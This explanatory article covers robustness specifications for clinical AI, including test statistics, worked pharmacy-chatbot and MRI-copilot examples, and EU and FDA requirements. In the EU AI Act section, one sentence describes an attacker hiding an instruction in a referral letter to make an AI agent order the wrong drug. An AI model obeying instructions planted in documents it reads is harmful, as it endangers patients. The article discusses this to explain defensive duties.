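# Prioritising robustness tests for clinical AI against a specification

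## Robustness, test suites and specifications in clinical AI

Robustness testing of clinical AI checks whether a system still performs its task when its inputs or setting differ from those its developers worked with. Hospitals replace scanners, patients describe symptoms in their own words, and medication lists arrive incomplete. Testers can check only some of these differences before a system goes into use. They can choose which ones by writing a robustness specification, a list of the conditions under which the system must keep working, and using it to select tests.

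Clinical AI covers several kinds of system that learn from data and are used in patient care. An image classifier assigns a label, such as the grade of a tumour, to a scan, photograph or tissue slide. A report generator drafts the text that a radiologist would otherwise write. A chatbot answers patients or clinicians. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) sketches one that handles requests for over-the-counter medicines. An agent uses software tools to read and write in the health record, so its mistake can be a wrong order or an altered note.

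Many of these systems now start from a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data, mostly without human labels, and then adapt to many tasks. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review of over 150 studies, describes two typical ways to train and adapt one. In the first, the model learns to reconstruct hidden parts of images, and developers then use a few labelled examples to train a small tumour classifier on top of it. In the second, the model learns to match images with text, and a user can then ask it a question about a new image.

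How a foundation model is adapted affects its robustness. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of fine-tuning two segmentation models, which outline organs or lesions. Models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights, lost nearly twice as much performance on altered images as fully retrained models did. A good result for a foundation model therefore may not hold for a product that a company builds on it.

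### Robustness, accuracy, consistency and fairness

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, uses an international standard's definition of a robust system as one that performs about as well when circumstances vary. The definition doesn't specify which aspects of performance must hold up or under which changes. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on European AI standards, calls these questions "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". Calling a model robust means little without answering both. For example, a classifier may keep finding tumours in blurred images but raise far more false alarms, or it may tolerate blur but fail on images from a new scanner.

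Accuracy is closeness to the true answer under one set of conditions. Robustness compares performance under two. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under the original ones and cap the result at 1:

R = min(Acc_changed / Acc_original, 1)

A classifier whose accuracy falls from 92% to 69% scores 0.75, while one that falls from 80% to 78% scores 0.975 despite starting out less accurate. Even a poor model can score well on this ratio. A model that is right half the time under all conditions scores a perfect 1, so a tester needs both the ratio and the accuracy. Real models differ widely on this measure. When Cui and colleagues altered medical images and asked models questions about them, the performance of models built for medicine dropped by less than 20%, while that of Gemini-2.5-flash,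 a general-purpose model, dropped by 54%.

Reliability under repetition, a separate property, is whether a system does the same thing when given the same input again. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, take the success rate p, and compute (2p − 1)². Five successes in five runs give 1, and three in five give 0.04. Five failures in five runs also give 1, because an agent that always fails is consistent. They tested 15 models on general-assistant and customer-service tasks, none of them clinical, and this score was low throughout. On robustness, most models handled tool failures and reformatted data well, but many struggled when the same instruction was reworded. Terminology is unsettled, and both Rabanser and colleagues and the ISO/IEC quality standard 25059 count robustness as one part of reliability.

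*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025), a consensus guideline by 117 experts, defines fairness as the same performance across individuals and groups. A skin-lesion classifier that does 15 points worse on dark skin with every camera is unfair, even though it is robust to changes of camera. If its performance instead collapsed equally for everyone after a change in image compression, it would be fair but not robust. Fairness and robustness overlap when the patient population changes, for instance when a hospital with older patients adopts the tool. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) found this overlap in the literature. For diagnostic support, Xian and colleagues recommend measuring either the disparity between subgroups or the accuracy in the worst-performing one.

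### The parts of a test

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system that drafts reports from brain MRI scans, and its developers trained it on images from two manufacturers' scanners. The hospital then buys a scanner from a different manufacturer, and the new images differ from the training images in contrast and noise. Such a difference between development data and data in use is a *distribution shift*. Its concrete cause, here the new scanner, is the *degradation mechanism*. Several mechanisms can affect the same task at once. For example, the new scanner may arrive in the same month that the hospital admits more patients who move during scans.

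To study movement alone, a tester can add the streaks that movement produces to a sharp scan. This deliberate change is a *perturbation*. The streaked scan and a way of judging the resulting report make up a *test case*, and three hundred such cases covering movement, cropping and the new scanner form a *test suite*. The *test oracle* is whatever is used to judge whether the report is acceptable, such as a radiologist who reads the draft, a reference label, a fixed rule or another model.

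A perturbation is useful only if the tester knows how it should affect the output. Usually the output should stay the same. *Ensuring Safety and Trust*, a study of language models in medicine, rewrote 100 exam questions in lay language, and a domain expert then had to check each one for a change of meaning. Sometimes the output should change. The MRI system that Xian and colleagues describe may refuse to write a report when image quality is too low, so a test that marks every refusal as an error would penalise correct behaviour.

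Balendran and colleagues sorted the sources of robustness problems covered in 274 healthcare studies into eight groups. Four mainly concern how developers build a model: wrong training labels, rare outcomes, the choice of input features, and the choice of model and training method. The other four are more directly relevant to testing a finished system: altered inputs, missing data, new populations or settings, and deliberate attacks. Altered inputs accounted for 27% of the combinations of specialty, data, model and robustness concept that the review counted. Researchers tend to study whatever is easy to study with their data. For example, work on missing data clustered in clinical records, and only one study tried deliberate attacks on clinical notes.

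### Why learned models are hard to test

A program that computes a drug dose from weight and kidney function follows a formula, so a tester can work out the correct dose by hand and compare it with the program's output. If one answer is wrong, the program has a bug. This method does not work for learned models. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board, which certifies software testers, built version 2.0 of its *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026) around the consequences: the models behave probabilistically, test oracles (ways to determine the correct output) are hard to define, and testing requires statistics.

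A diagnostic model will make some errors, so a tester has to estimate its error rate rather than judge it on one wrong answer. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 scans right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is about 84% to 96%. That range is too wide to reliably reveal a five-point drop on a new scanner. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%, with different patients on each scanner, a tester needs roughly 690 labelled scans from each. Testing a simulated artefact usually takes fewer, because the tester can add it to the same scans and compare each one with its original. Language models add further variation because their answers can differ between runs. Rabanser and colleagues saw this even with the randomness setting at zero, in the models that have one.

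The right answer often has to come from an expert, who may be unsure. Balendran and colleagues describe datasets in which no laboratory test confirmed the diagnosis, so the ground truth is a consensus among annotators who disagreed. Other datasets infer the disease from the prescribed treatment, or use labels that software extracted from text. Free text is even harder to assess, because many different reports on one scan are acceptable. An automatic score that counts shared words will rate "fracture" and "no fracture" as similar. RadGraph F1, one of the alternatives Xian and colleagues list, compares the clinical findings in two reports and the relations between them.

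Mistakes in the oracle, the standard used to judge a model's outputs, look like mistakes in the model. Rabanser and colleagues used a customer-service benchmark in which earlier research had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. When they kept only the 26 sound tasks, the same agents' measured accuracy rose significantly.

There are also too many possible inputs to test them all. The number of possible greyscale images of 512 by 512 pixels with 256 shades has more than 630,000 digits. Nearly all of these images are noise, so testers think in terms of conditions such as scanner maker, artefact and age group. Even ten conditions with four values each make 1,048,576 combinations. A tester can see in the dose program's code that all adults follow the same rule, and so test only one or two of them. A neural network has no such readable rule, so success on one 60-year-old's scan does not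 guarantee success on another's.

### What developers have tested

Xian and colleagues examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models and recorded which robustness tests their developers had described.

| Evidence of robustness | Share of models |
|---|---|
| No robustness assessment | 31.4% |
| Consistent performance across several datasets | 33.3% |
| Data from external sites | 9.8% |
| Shifted data | 5.9% |
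| Synthetic data | 3.9% |

Some developers ran more than one kind of test, so a model can count in several rows. The percentages fit a total of 51 models, which would mean 16 with no assessment and two with synthetic data. The sample was not random. According to the companion repository, the team gathered models from existing lists, review papers and web searches, and most dated from 2023 and 2024. The survey included only documented tests, and some developers may have run others they never published. Practice has changed since then, at least in pathology. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, reports that newer models such as GenBio-PathFM come with robustness benchmark scores as well as accuracy scores.

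The robustness claims for a third of the models were based on consistent results across datasets. Xian and colleagues call this a convenient proxy but object that the relationships between the datasets are generally unknown. Two datasets may come from the same hospitals and scanners, in which case a good score on the second adds little evidence. This category of evidence also includes public datasets that developers had used for fine-tuning. Datasets can also differ in ways that offset each other. If the second has worse images but easier cases, the two scores may match and hide the effect of the worse images.

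Pathology provides a well-documented example of how related datasets could mislead. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, and models pick up these differences. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong and colleagues (2025) examined the 50 images each model represented as most similar to a given image, and compared the influence of a shared cancer type with that of a shared medical centre. Cancer type had the stronger influence in only one of ten models, Virchow2, and only marginally. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a prostate cancer benchmark, summarises the consequences: for all but one of the ten models, the centre could be predicted from the model's representation with 93–99% accuracy, and classification errors were traced to misleading images from the same centre.

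If one centre supplies most of the aggressive cancers in every dataset a developer uses, a model that recognises that centre's stain will score well on all of them, and the results will look consistent until a new hospital starts using the tool. Newer models have the same underlying problem. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) found robustness deficits in all 20 models it evaluated. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that correcting the stain colours and the models' internal representations together did not remove the drop in performance between centres.

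Data from an external site are better evidence, because the developer knows that the model has not seen them. Lekadir and colleagues highly recommend such tests, both for research prototypes and for tools in clinical use. But a lower score at a new hospital combines the effects of differences in scanners, staff and patients. A perturbation test isolates a single cause but is less realistic. A careful team will want both kinds of test, and both take expert time.

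Experts' time runs out quickly. The benchmark by Cui and colleagues contains 40 types of perturbation. Checking 40 conditions with 100 cases each would require experts to judge 4,000 outputs, taking about 333 hours at five minutes each. Forty conditions also form 780 pairs, and checking every pair in the same way would take 6,500 hours for one version of one system. Software engineers who do not have time to run every test run the most important ones first. They call this test case prioritisation, and Xian and colleagues base their proposal on it. A clinical team must likewise decide which conditions the experts will check and which will go untested.

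## What a robustness specification must state

Xian and colleagues propose that a clinical team make this choice by writing a separate robustness specification for each task. Each entry is a *priority scenario*, a condition the team expects in use and that could make the system fail.

Each entry must state the degradation mechanism (robustness to what) and the performance measure that has to be maintained despite it (robustness of what). For a system that drafts MRI reports, the mechanism might be patients moving during the scan, and the measure might be the share of tumours that the reports mention.

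Ideally, a tester would also work out how each mechanism causes the drop in performance. Xian and colleagues consider this too resource-intensive for every kind of user interaction, and impractical for users who cannot inspect the model or learn how its developers built it. They think it is enough to check that performance survives the conditions people commonly anticipate in the clinical setting. This makes testing feasible but leaves conditions nobody anticipated untested.

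### Two example specifications

Xian and colleagues wrote specifications for two imagined systems that they think existing research could produce. One is a chatbot that advises patients on over-the-counter medicines and can generate a medication request. The other is a copilot that drafts a radiology report from one or more MRI images. The table groups the entries from both specifications by subject and keeps the original numbering.

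| Subject | Pharmacy chatbot | MRI report copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Length of conversation | 1. Up to 12 turns about primary care medicines | 1. Up to 15 turns, comparing up to five images |
| Vocabulary | 2. Specialist terms, including major companies' products | 6. Specialist terms |
| Equipment and settings | – | 2. Scanners from the top four vendors; 3. Differences in acquisition mode, contrast, cropping or masking, and resolution |
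| Poor or missing input | 3. Some patient information missing (may refuse if the patient won't supply enough) | 4. Common artefacts (may refuse if quality is too low) |
| Medical content | 4. Drug combinations, recommended amounts and dose limits; 5. Adverse drug interactions and patient history | 5. Major organs and body sections (may refuse images that don't look like human anatomy); 7. Spatial relations in anatomy; 8. Order in which signs of disease appear |
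| Local supply | 6. Stock and provider preference | – |
| Limits of authority | 7. Refuses requests for prescription drugs | – |
| Wording | 8. Paraphrases and typos | 9. Paraphrases and typos |
| Out-of-scope requests | 9. Off-topic requests and drugs that don't exist | 10. Off-topic requests and images that aren't MRI |

Some of these entries, such as scanner vendors, artefacts and typos, are degradation mechanisms that a tester can vary while the clinical question stays the same. Others, such as anatomy and drug interactions, are subjects the system has to know about, and the tester still has to decide what to vary. The limits on conversation length and prescription drugs define the system's job.

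The wording on refusals also affects scoring. The chatbot *will* refuse a request for a prescription drug, so supplying the drug is always a failure. It *may* refuse when a patient withholds information, so a tester should accept either a refusal or safe advice that allows for the missing information.

None of the 19 entries names a performance measure, although the proposal treats the measure as half of what a specification needs.

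### Kinds of robustness

Xian and colleagues also list 17 robustness concepts, many of which overlap. Six are especially useful for finding missing entries because each concerns a different aspect of how the system will be used.

| Question | Term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system work for every group of patients? | Group robustness | The copilot reads scans of 80-year-olds as well as scans of 40-year-olds |
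| Does it work with every manufacturer's equipment? | Vendor robustness | Reports stay accurate after the hospital changes scanners |
| Does it keep working over time? | Longitudinal robustness | The chatbot still gives safe advice two years later, when shops sell new products |
| Does it work when a disease becomes more or less common? | Prevalence-shift robustness | A flu classifier is useful both in summer and during an epidemic |
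| Does its medical knowledge hold up when names or details change? | Knowledge robustness | The chatbot recognises a drug by its brand name |
| Does it treat each single case consistently? | Instance robustness | Ten wordings of one patient's question lead to the same advice |

Neither example specification has an entry for patient groups, change over time or disease prevalence. The copilot could pass all ten of its entries on scans of middle-aged adults and then do badly on older patients. A team that went through the six questions would notice these gaps before testing.

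Uncertainty-aware robustness, another concept on the list, concerns whether a system recognises that it lacks the information to answer. Xian and colleagues suggest showing a model a chest X-ray and asking it to diagnose a knee injury. They note that robustness evaluations have not yet included the uncertainty clinicians often face, such as a history that fits two diagnoses.

### Average, subgroup and worst-case measures

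Average accuracy depends on which cases the tester includes. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The same software is 94% accurate on a test of 900 cats and 100 dogs, 86% accurate on 100 cats and 900 dogs, and 90.7% accurate when cats and dogs appear in the proportions found in Germany.

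A change in prevalence can raise a classifier's accuracy while making its alarms less reliable. Suppose a classifier detects 85% of cancers and correctly clears 95% of healthy patients. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have cancer, its accuracy is 90%, and 94% of its alarms are correct. In a screening programme where 1% have cancer, its accuracy rises to 94.9%, but only 15% of its alarms are correct, because almost all the patients are healthy and 5% of them trigger false alarms. The classifier could therefore meet a specification that protected only accuracy, even though most of its alarms were false.

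If group g makes up a share w_g of patients and the system has accuracy a_g in that group, three common measures are:

- average accuracy = Σ w_g × a_g
- subgroup gap = highest a_g − lowest a_g
- worst-group accuracy = lowest a_g

An average suits a task in which errors are mild, easy to correct and about equally serious for everyone, such as handling typos in questions about a pharmacy's stock. The shares w_g should then match the mix of patients expected in use. An average is less suitable when some errors do much more harm than others. Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, warn that a system with acceptable average quality is still dangerous if its worst errors fall in high-risk cases.

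Subgroup measures suit diagnosis, where a system can fail one group of patients, or everyone scanned on one machine, while its average performance hardly changes. The gap between groups should not be the only measure, because a developer can close it by making the system worse for the best-served group. Worst-group accuracy avoids this problem but needs enough patients in each group. Suppose a system is 90% accurate in each of eight groups, and a tester checks 20 patients per group. About two times in three, at least one group will score 80% or lower by chance.

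A worst-case measure can also apply to each patient. The tester puts one patient's question in ten different wordings and counts the case as a pass only if all ten answers are acceptable. Two chatbots that each answer 95% of all wordings correctly can have different pass rates on this measure. If one fails on every wording for 5% of patients and answers the rest correctly, it passes 95% of cases. If the other makes its errors at random, it passes only about 60% (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599). Xian and colleagues consider robustness at this level important where every case must meet a minimum standard. Drug interactions are a good candidate, because one wrong answer can put a patient in hospital.

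### Turning an entry into a test

The chatbot's fifth entry, on adverse drug interactions and patient history, is a few words long. The table compares it with a test that a team could run. The values in the right-hand column are invented for illustration.

| Element | Published entry | Runnable test |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Patients who use the chatbot | Adults who want pain relief and take a regular prescription medicine |
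| Change made | Not given | The patient mentions the prescription medicine in passing, by brand name or misspelt |
| Acceptable output | Not given | No request for the interacting product, and a warning or a referral to a pharmacist |
| Measure | Not given | Share of unsafe conversations; share of needless refusals |
| Threshold | Not given | Under 1% unsafe and under 10% needless refusals, each with 95% confidence |
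| Sample size | Not given | 299 altered conversations, their 299 originals and 100 controls |

*Population.* The team starts by modifying an existing clinical vignette or case report, as Xian and colleagues suggest. One vignette might describe a man with back pain who takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and asks for ibuprofen. Taking both raises the risk of serious bleeding. Pharmacists then choose many other pairs of interacting drugs and write vignettes for them.

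The specification must state the change being tested. In the original conversation, the chatbot asks about other medicines and the man answers "warfarin". In the altered one, he mentions warfarin by its brand name while describing a recent hospital visit, and asks for ibuprofen two turns later. The medical facts are identical, so the chatbot should reach the same conclusion. If it fails on both versions, it probably lacks information about the interaction. If it fails only on the altered one, it has that information but failed to detect that the man takes warfarin, which needs a different repair.

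To be acceptable, the chatbot's output must not include a request for ibuprofen, and it must either explain the danger or send the man to a pharmacist. A bare refusal is harder to judge, but this test counts it as unsafe because the man may then buy ibuprofen from a shelf. The specification allows refusal when a patient withholds information, but this man has supplied it.

*Controls.* A chatbot that sent every patient to a pharmacist would pass the test described so far but be useless. The test therefore includes control conversations in which the patient takes a medicine with no important interaction, such as the thyroid hormone levothyroxine with ibuprofen, and a refusal counts as a failure.

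*Threshold and sample size.* Wiesbrock treats each test case as a trial that passes or fails, so the required quality determines how many cases a tester needs. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this chance drops below 5% at n = 299. A chatbot that makes no unsafe recommendation in 299 conversations therefore meets the 1% threshold with 95% confidence. If the team allows one failure, it needs 473 conversations. On the controls, the chatbot meets the 10% limit with the same confidence if it needlessly refuses at most four requests in 100.

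The zero-failure rule needs relatively few trials, but it can fail chatbots that meet the requirement. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would fail the test 78% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the team wrote 299 conversations about only ten drug pairs, a chatbot could pass by handling just those ten correctly. The vignettes have to cover many pairs, preferably drawn at random from a longer list.

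The test uses 698 conversations in total. At five minutes per conversation, experts would need about 58 hours for one of the chatbot's nine entries. A stricter limit of 0.1% would raise the number of altered conversations alone to 2,995.

Neither specification gives a threshold or sample size for any of its listed conditions, although Xian and colleagues describe each system as "extensively tested" under them. One company could try 20 drug pairs and another 2,000, and both could claim to have covered the entry. The specifications also don't define "common" artefacts or name the top four scanner vendors. Xian and colleagues offer them as illustrations in a short commentary, and expect specifications to help regulators construct numerical risk thresholds later. They also point out that specific biomedical applications lack an agreed minimum level of safety. Until one exists, each team has to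 choose and defend its own numbers.

### The operational design domain

Developers of automated vehicles have a similar problem, because they cannot test every road in all weathers. They define an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which a driving system must work. A company might restrict a vehicle to marked motorways in daylight without snow. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) lists rain, time of day, light, fog, lane markings, road type and location among the conditions that a fully automated vehicle must recognise. In the original text, the manufacturer sets the boundaries. The vehicle must detect when a condition no longer holds, anticipate leaving its domain, and stop safely at the boundary.

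The example specifications have no general rule like the driving rule. The copilot's second entry covers scanners from four vendors but does not specify what the copilot should do with an image from a fifth. Under the driving rule, the copilot would have to recognise the unfamiliar scanner and pass the case to a radiologist. This is feasible because image files usually record the manufacturer. The system cannot detect other boundaries. For example, a chatbot cannot tell that a patient forgot to mention warfarin, so it has to ask about it.

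How much the system itself must detect depends on who is in control. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) deals separately with driver assistance, where a human keeps control of the car. A radiologist who checks every draft has similar control and may notice that an image is unsuitable. A patient using a pharmacy chatbot alone usually can't check its work in this way.

An operational design domain does not include a performance measure. The European Commission requires manufacturers to set acceptance criteria separately, taking into account accident data and how well careful human drivers perform. The first global rules for automated driving similarly require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A clinical team could set a threshold in the same way, by giving pharmacists the altered conversations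 and counting how many interactions they miss.

The driving literature also pays more attention to how conditions depend on each other. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the list of parameters and their ranges from the relations between them, such as how an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather. In MRI, patients in pain may move more, so motion artefacts may be most common in the sickest patients. A specification that lists artefacts and disease separately can miss this. Wiesbrock adds an estimate of how often each combination occurs, so that testers can draw cases in realistic proportions.

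Medicine already has a rough counterpart, the intended use statement, in which a manufacturer describes what a product is for. The study *How AI should be used in radiology* checked the statements of commercial products for six items: medical indication, body part, patient population, user, environment and operating principle. The copilot's specification covers body parts but names no patient population, clinical setting or medical indication. If it began with these three missing items, a tester would know whose scans to collect.

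### Models with no fixed task

Both a robustness specification and an operational design domain depend on knowing what the system is for. A general-purpose chatbot may summarise a discharge letter, explain a blood result and suggest a painkiller. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that evaluating the risks of such a model is intractable without defined operating conditions, because it has too many applications. Khlaaf proposes assessing each intended use separately. Similarly, aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no standard approval for a generic vehicle.

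For each use, Khlaaf has assessors work through five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm can arise, protected characteristics such as race and age, and assets such as data. They look for hazards in combinations of these. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin cancer classifier whose training data under-represent some groups may miss cancers on non-white skin. Working through protected characteristics would have produced the entry on patient groups that both published specifications lack.

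A hospital that uses one general model for three tasks would write three specifications. All three might cover typos, but a good result on one task doesn't carry over to the others, because a misspelt word in a discharge letter is usually harmless, while a misspelt drug name can lead to the wrong medicine. The hospital can also block the model from being used for other tasks and test whether the block works.

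This approach works less well for a chatbot open to the public. Its developer can find out which health questions people ask most, write specifications for those, and disclose that the rest are untested. Tests against these specifications provide evidence about only those uses, so they don't justify calling the whole model robust.

A specification for a general model must also identify exactly what the team tested. Xian and colleagues point out that instructions, external tools and retrieved documents can all change how a foundation model behaves after its release. A hospital that rewrites its instructions to the model may invalidate earlier results. Being able to change the model's behaviour after release also makes some failures easier to fix. Xian and colleagues rate changing the prompt, which the user can do, as low-cost, and changing the model's weights, which the provider must do, as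 high-cost.

### Systems made of several models

Some clinical systems pass each case through several models. Zabolotnii and colleagues describe a design in which fixed clinical rules form the core and language models check the results against the patient's context. Cheap models sort incoming messages, mid-priced ones screen for discrepancies, and the most capable ones assess selected difficult cases. Humans review whatever remains unresolved or high-risk.

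Xian and colleagues suggest that parts of such a system may need different specifications, depending on how they affect each other and the whole. Suppose one model identifies messages about medicines, and another checks those messages for drug interactions. If the first recognises 97% of relevant messages and the second correctly checks 98% of those it receives, together they handle about 95% of relevant messages correctly. Each model could therefore pass a 96% threshold that the whole system fails.

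If a system includes a backup model, the specification needs entries for the whole system as well as for its parts, because testing each model separately cannot show how often they fail together. For example, if two models check the same prescriptions, each misses 5% of interactions, and their errors are independent, both should miss only 0.25%. But an unfamiliar brand name may cause both to fail at once, and the joint figure could then be as high as 5%.

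Human reviewers are part of the system too, and Zabolotnii and colleagues warn that too many false positives overload them. If a new message format raises false alarms from 2% to 8% of 1,000 daily messages, reviewers get 80 unnecessary cases a day instead of 20 and may read the real ones less carefully. A measure such as cases sent to reviewers per day would reveal the increase, even if the accuracy of every model held steady.

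### Who writes the specification and keeps it current

The developer knows the system best but also wants it to pass. A developer could drop the entry on missing patient information, test only complete histories and report excellent results. Xian and colleagues respond that those who write a specification should seek the research community's endorsement and take account of the system's permitted tasks and its users. A shared list would make a missing entry easy to notice. However, Xian and colleagues do not describe who would convene the community or settle disagreements. A shared list may also miss local conditions, such as an old scanner that only one hospital still uses.

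A developer may have good reasons to narrow a specification, such as supporting only four scanner vendors, but the product should enforce that limit. The driving rules suggest that when a developer removes a condition from the specification, it must add a test that the system detects that condition and declines the case or alerts a human. The developer should also report how many patients fall outside the limits. If a copilot declines 200 of 1,000 scans and is right on 95% of the rest, its accuracy looks good, but a fifth of patients get no report from it.

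Khlaaf objects that, in safety engineering, a system can cause harm while doing exactly what its specification requires. A pharmacy chatbot might pass the tests for every entry in its specification and still make it so easy to obtain painkillers that a patient with a stomach ulcer puts off seeing a doctor. Testing whether the chatbot keeps doing its job will not reveal this problem, so a team needs a separate analysis of what could go wrong when the system works as intended.

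Even a well-meaning team will leave things out. Christensen and colleagues observe that the operational design domains experts write for complex systems are often incomplete, and they derive the domain from recorded data instead. Each recorded set of conditions, such as a patient's age and a scan's slice thickness, becomes an anchor point. A new set of conditions x gets a score αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1 from each anchor i, and the score is higher when x is closer. The method combines the scores:

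α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

Two anchors with scores of 0.5 and 0.4 give a combined score of 0.7. Conditions with a combined score above a set threshold belong to the domain. If an example that people have marked as outside the domain gets too high a score, the method shrinks the area around the nearest anchors.

Christensen and colleagues validated the method on synthetic data and an aviation problem. It needs numerical parameters, so it suits scanner settings better than patients' descriptions of pain. It also relies on records of where people have used a system, which may differ from where it is safe. If a hospital had used a tool for adults on children for a year, the method would include children in the domain unless someone had marked their scans as outside it. Such misuse does occur. The Royal College of Radiologists gives an example in *Post-deployment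 monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging*, a case study of misdiagnosis in children when a tool was applied outside its intended use.

Xian and colleagues propose keeping specifications current by linking them to incident reporting. The entries would serve as a template for users' reports, so a pharmacist who noticed a missed drug interaction could file it under entry 5. Several reports under one entry would suggest that its test was too easy. A report that matched no entry would point to a missing condition, which the team could add before the next version.

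Such reports capture only the failures that people notice and connect to the system. A patient who has a bleed a week after taking ibuprofen may never mention the chatbot. So a team should also repeat its tests on a schedule and after known changes, such as the software and scanner updates that the Royal College of Radiologists covers in a separate appendix.

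## What regulators require and what they leave open

Many clinical AI systems also need a regulator's permission before their developers can sell them. European Union law and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both call for evidence of robustness. Their general rules set neither a maximum failure rate for a given condition nor a minimum number of test cases, so the developer must choose and defend both.

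### Intended use

The *intended use* of software, the manufacturer's statement of what it is for and for whom, helps determine whether it is a medical device. MDCG (2025), guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, defines medical device software as software intended to fulfil a medical purpose. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the FDA does not regulate a product as a device merely because it includes AI. The same language model can therefore be a medical device when it advises on insulin but not when it books appointments.

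A device's intended use sets the outer limit of what the manufacturer must test. A company that sells the MRI copilot for adults with suspected brain tumours does not have to show that the copilot can read children's knees. A narrower intended use reduces the number of tests required, but also the number of customers. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that takes companies through FDA review, gives the example of an UpDoc device that the FDA cleared in December 2025. In this device, a language model handles the conversation, with a fixed protocol behind it. Tests of such a device can concentrate on whether the model passes patients' answers to the protocol correctly.

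A manufacturer cannot narrow the limit through its instructions alone. The EU's AI Act defines intended purpose by sales material as well as instructions, so an advertisement showing the copilot reading a child's scan could extend the intended purpose to children. The Act also requires manufacturers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Use on children is foreseeable for an adult imaging tool, since the Royal College of Radiologists has already described misdiagnoses from such use.

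Test results can also narrow a device's intended use. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) warns that poor performance in a subgroup could make a device unsafe for those patients and so reduce the population it is intended for. A copilot that fails on patients over 80 might still reach the market with an upper age limit.

### The EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to high-risk systems. According to Taylor Wessing's *When is a medical device including AI subject to the AI Act?*, a medical device counts as high-risk if the AI is either the product itself or a safety component, and device law requires an independent assessor, called a notified body, to check the device.

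Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, especially those from interaction with people or other systems. The article mentions backup systems and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after release, the developer must also limit the risk that the system's biased outputs become its future inputs.

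The article separately requires systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must guard against tampering with training data or pre-trained components, and against inputs designed to make the model err. For example, an attacker could hide an instruction in a referral letter to make an agent order the wrong drug. A specification that lists only everyday conditions, such as typos and new scanners, would not cover this duty.

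The terms "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" do not set a measure or a threshold. Article 9 is more specific. It requires developers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose. The pharmacy test's limit of 1% unsafe conversations would be such a threshold. A developer could instead set a limit of 20%, and an assessor would have to judge whether that suited the purpose. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy and robustness that the developer tested, along with known circumstances that may affect them. A hospital could check these instructions to see whether the copilot's results cover its own scanner.

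These duties were due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from 2026, moved the date to 2 August 2028. Manufacturers must already follow the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires software to perform repeatably and reliably in line with its intended use.

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. A developer that follows one is legally presumed to meet the matching part of the Act, but only after the European Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline. In October 2025 their draft on quality management became the first to reach public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote. A separate standard, still unfinished, will cover accuracy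 and robustness. Because it is meant for every kind of high-risk AI, including hiring software, it is unlikely to specify how many drug interactions a chatbot may miss.

### The FDA's 2025 draft guidance

The FDA issued its draft guidance in January 2025, and the version on its website is still marked "Draft – Not for Implementation". Even if the guidance were finalised, a company could depart from its recommendations as long as it satisfied the law in another way.

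For performance validation, the FDA recommends testing on data independent of the development data. It also recommends providing results for the whole intended-use population and for subgroups. The subgroups should generally cover sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site, equipment (such as the brand of camera) and, where relevant, the user's skill level.

The subgroup results may still be weak evidence. A company needs enough patients in a subgroup for a statistically reliable result only if it makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise, the FDA suggests "reasonable numbers" of patients. If a classifier is right on 18 of 20 patients in a subgroup, its true accuracy there could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%.

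The draft also recommends measuring repeatability and reproducibility where feasible. In a repeatability study, a tester might scan the same test object several times on one machine and compare the outputs. A reproducibility study would change the machine or the operator, for example. These studies can use simulated data or test objects as well as patients' data, so they don't have to use many expert-labelled cases.

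The FDA covers robustness itself in one sentence of the section on validation. Companies should assess it against "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use", as appropriate and according to risk. The FDA does not list those changes, but a robustness specification can. A reviewer can then dispute specific choices, such as including motion artefacts but not a fifth scanner vendor.

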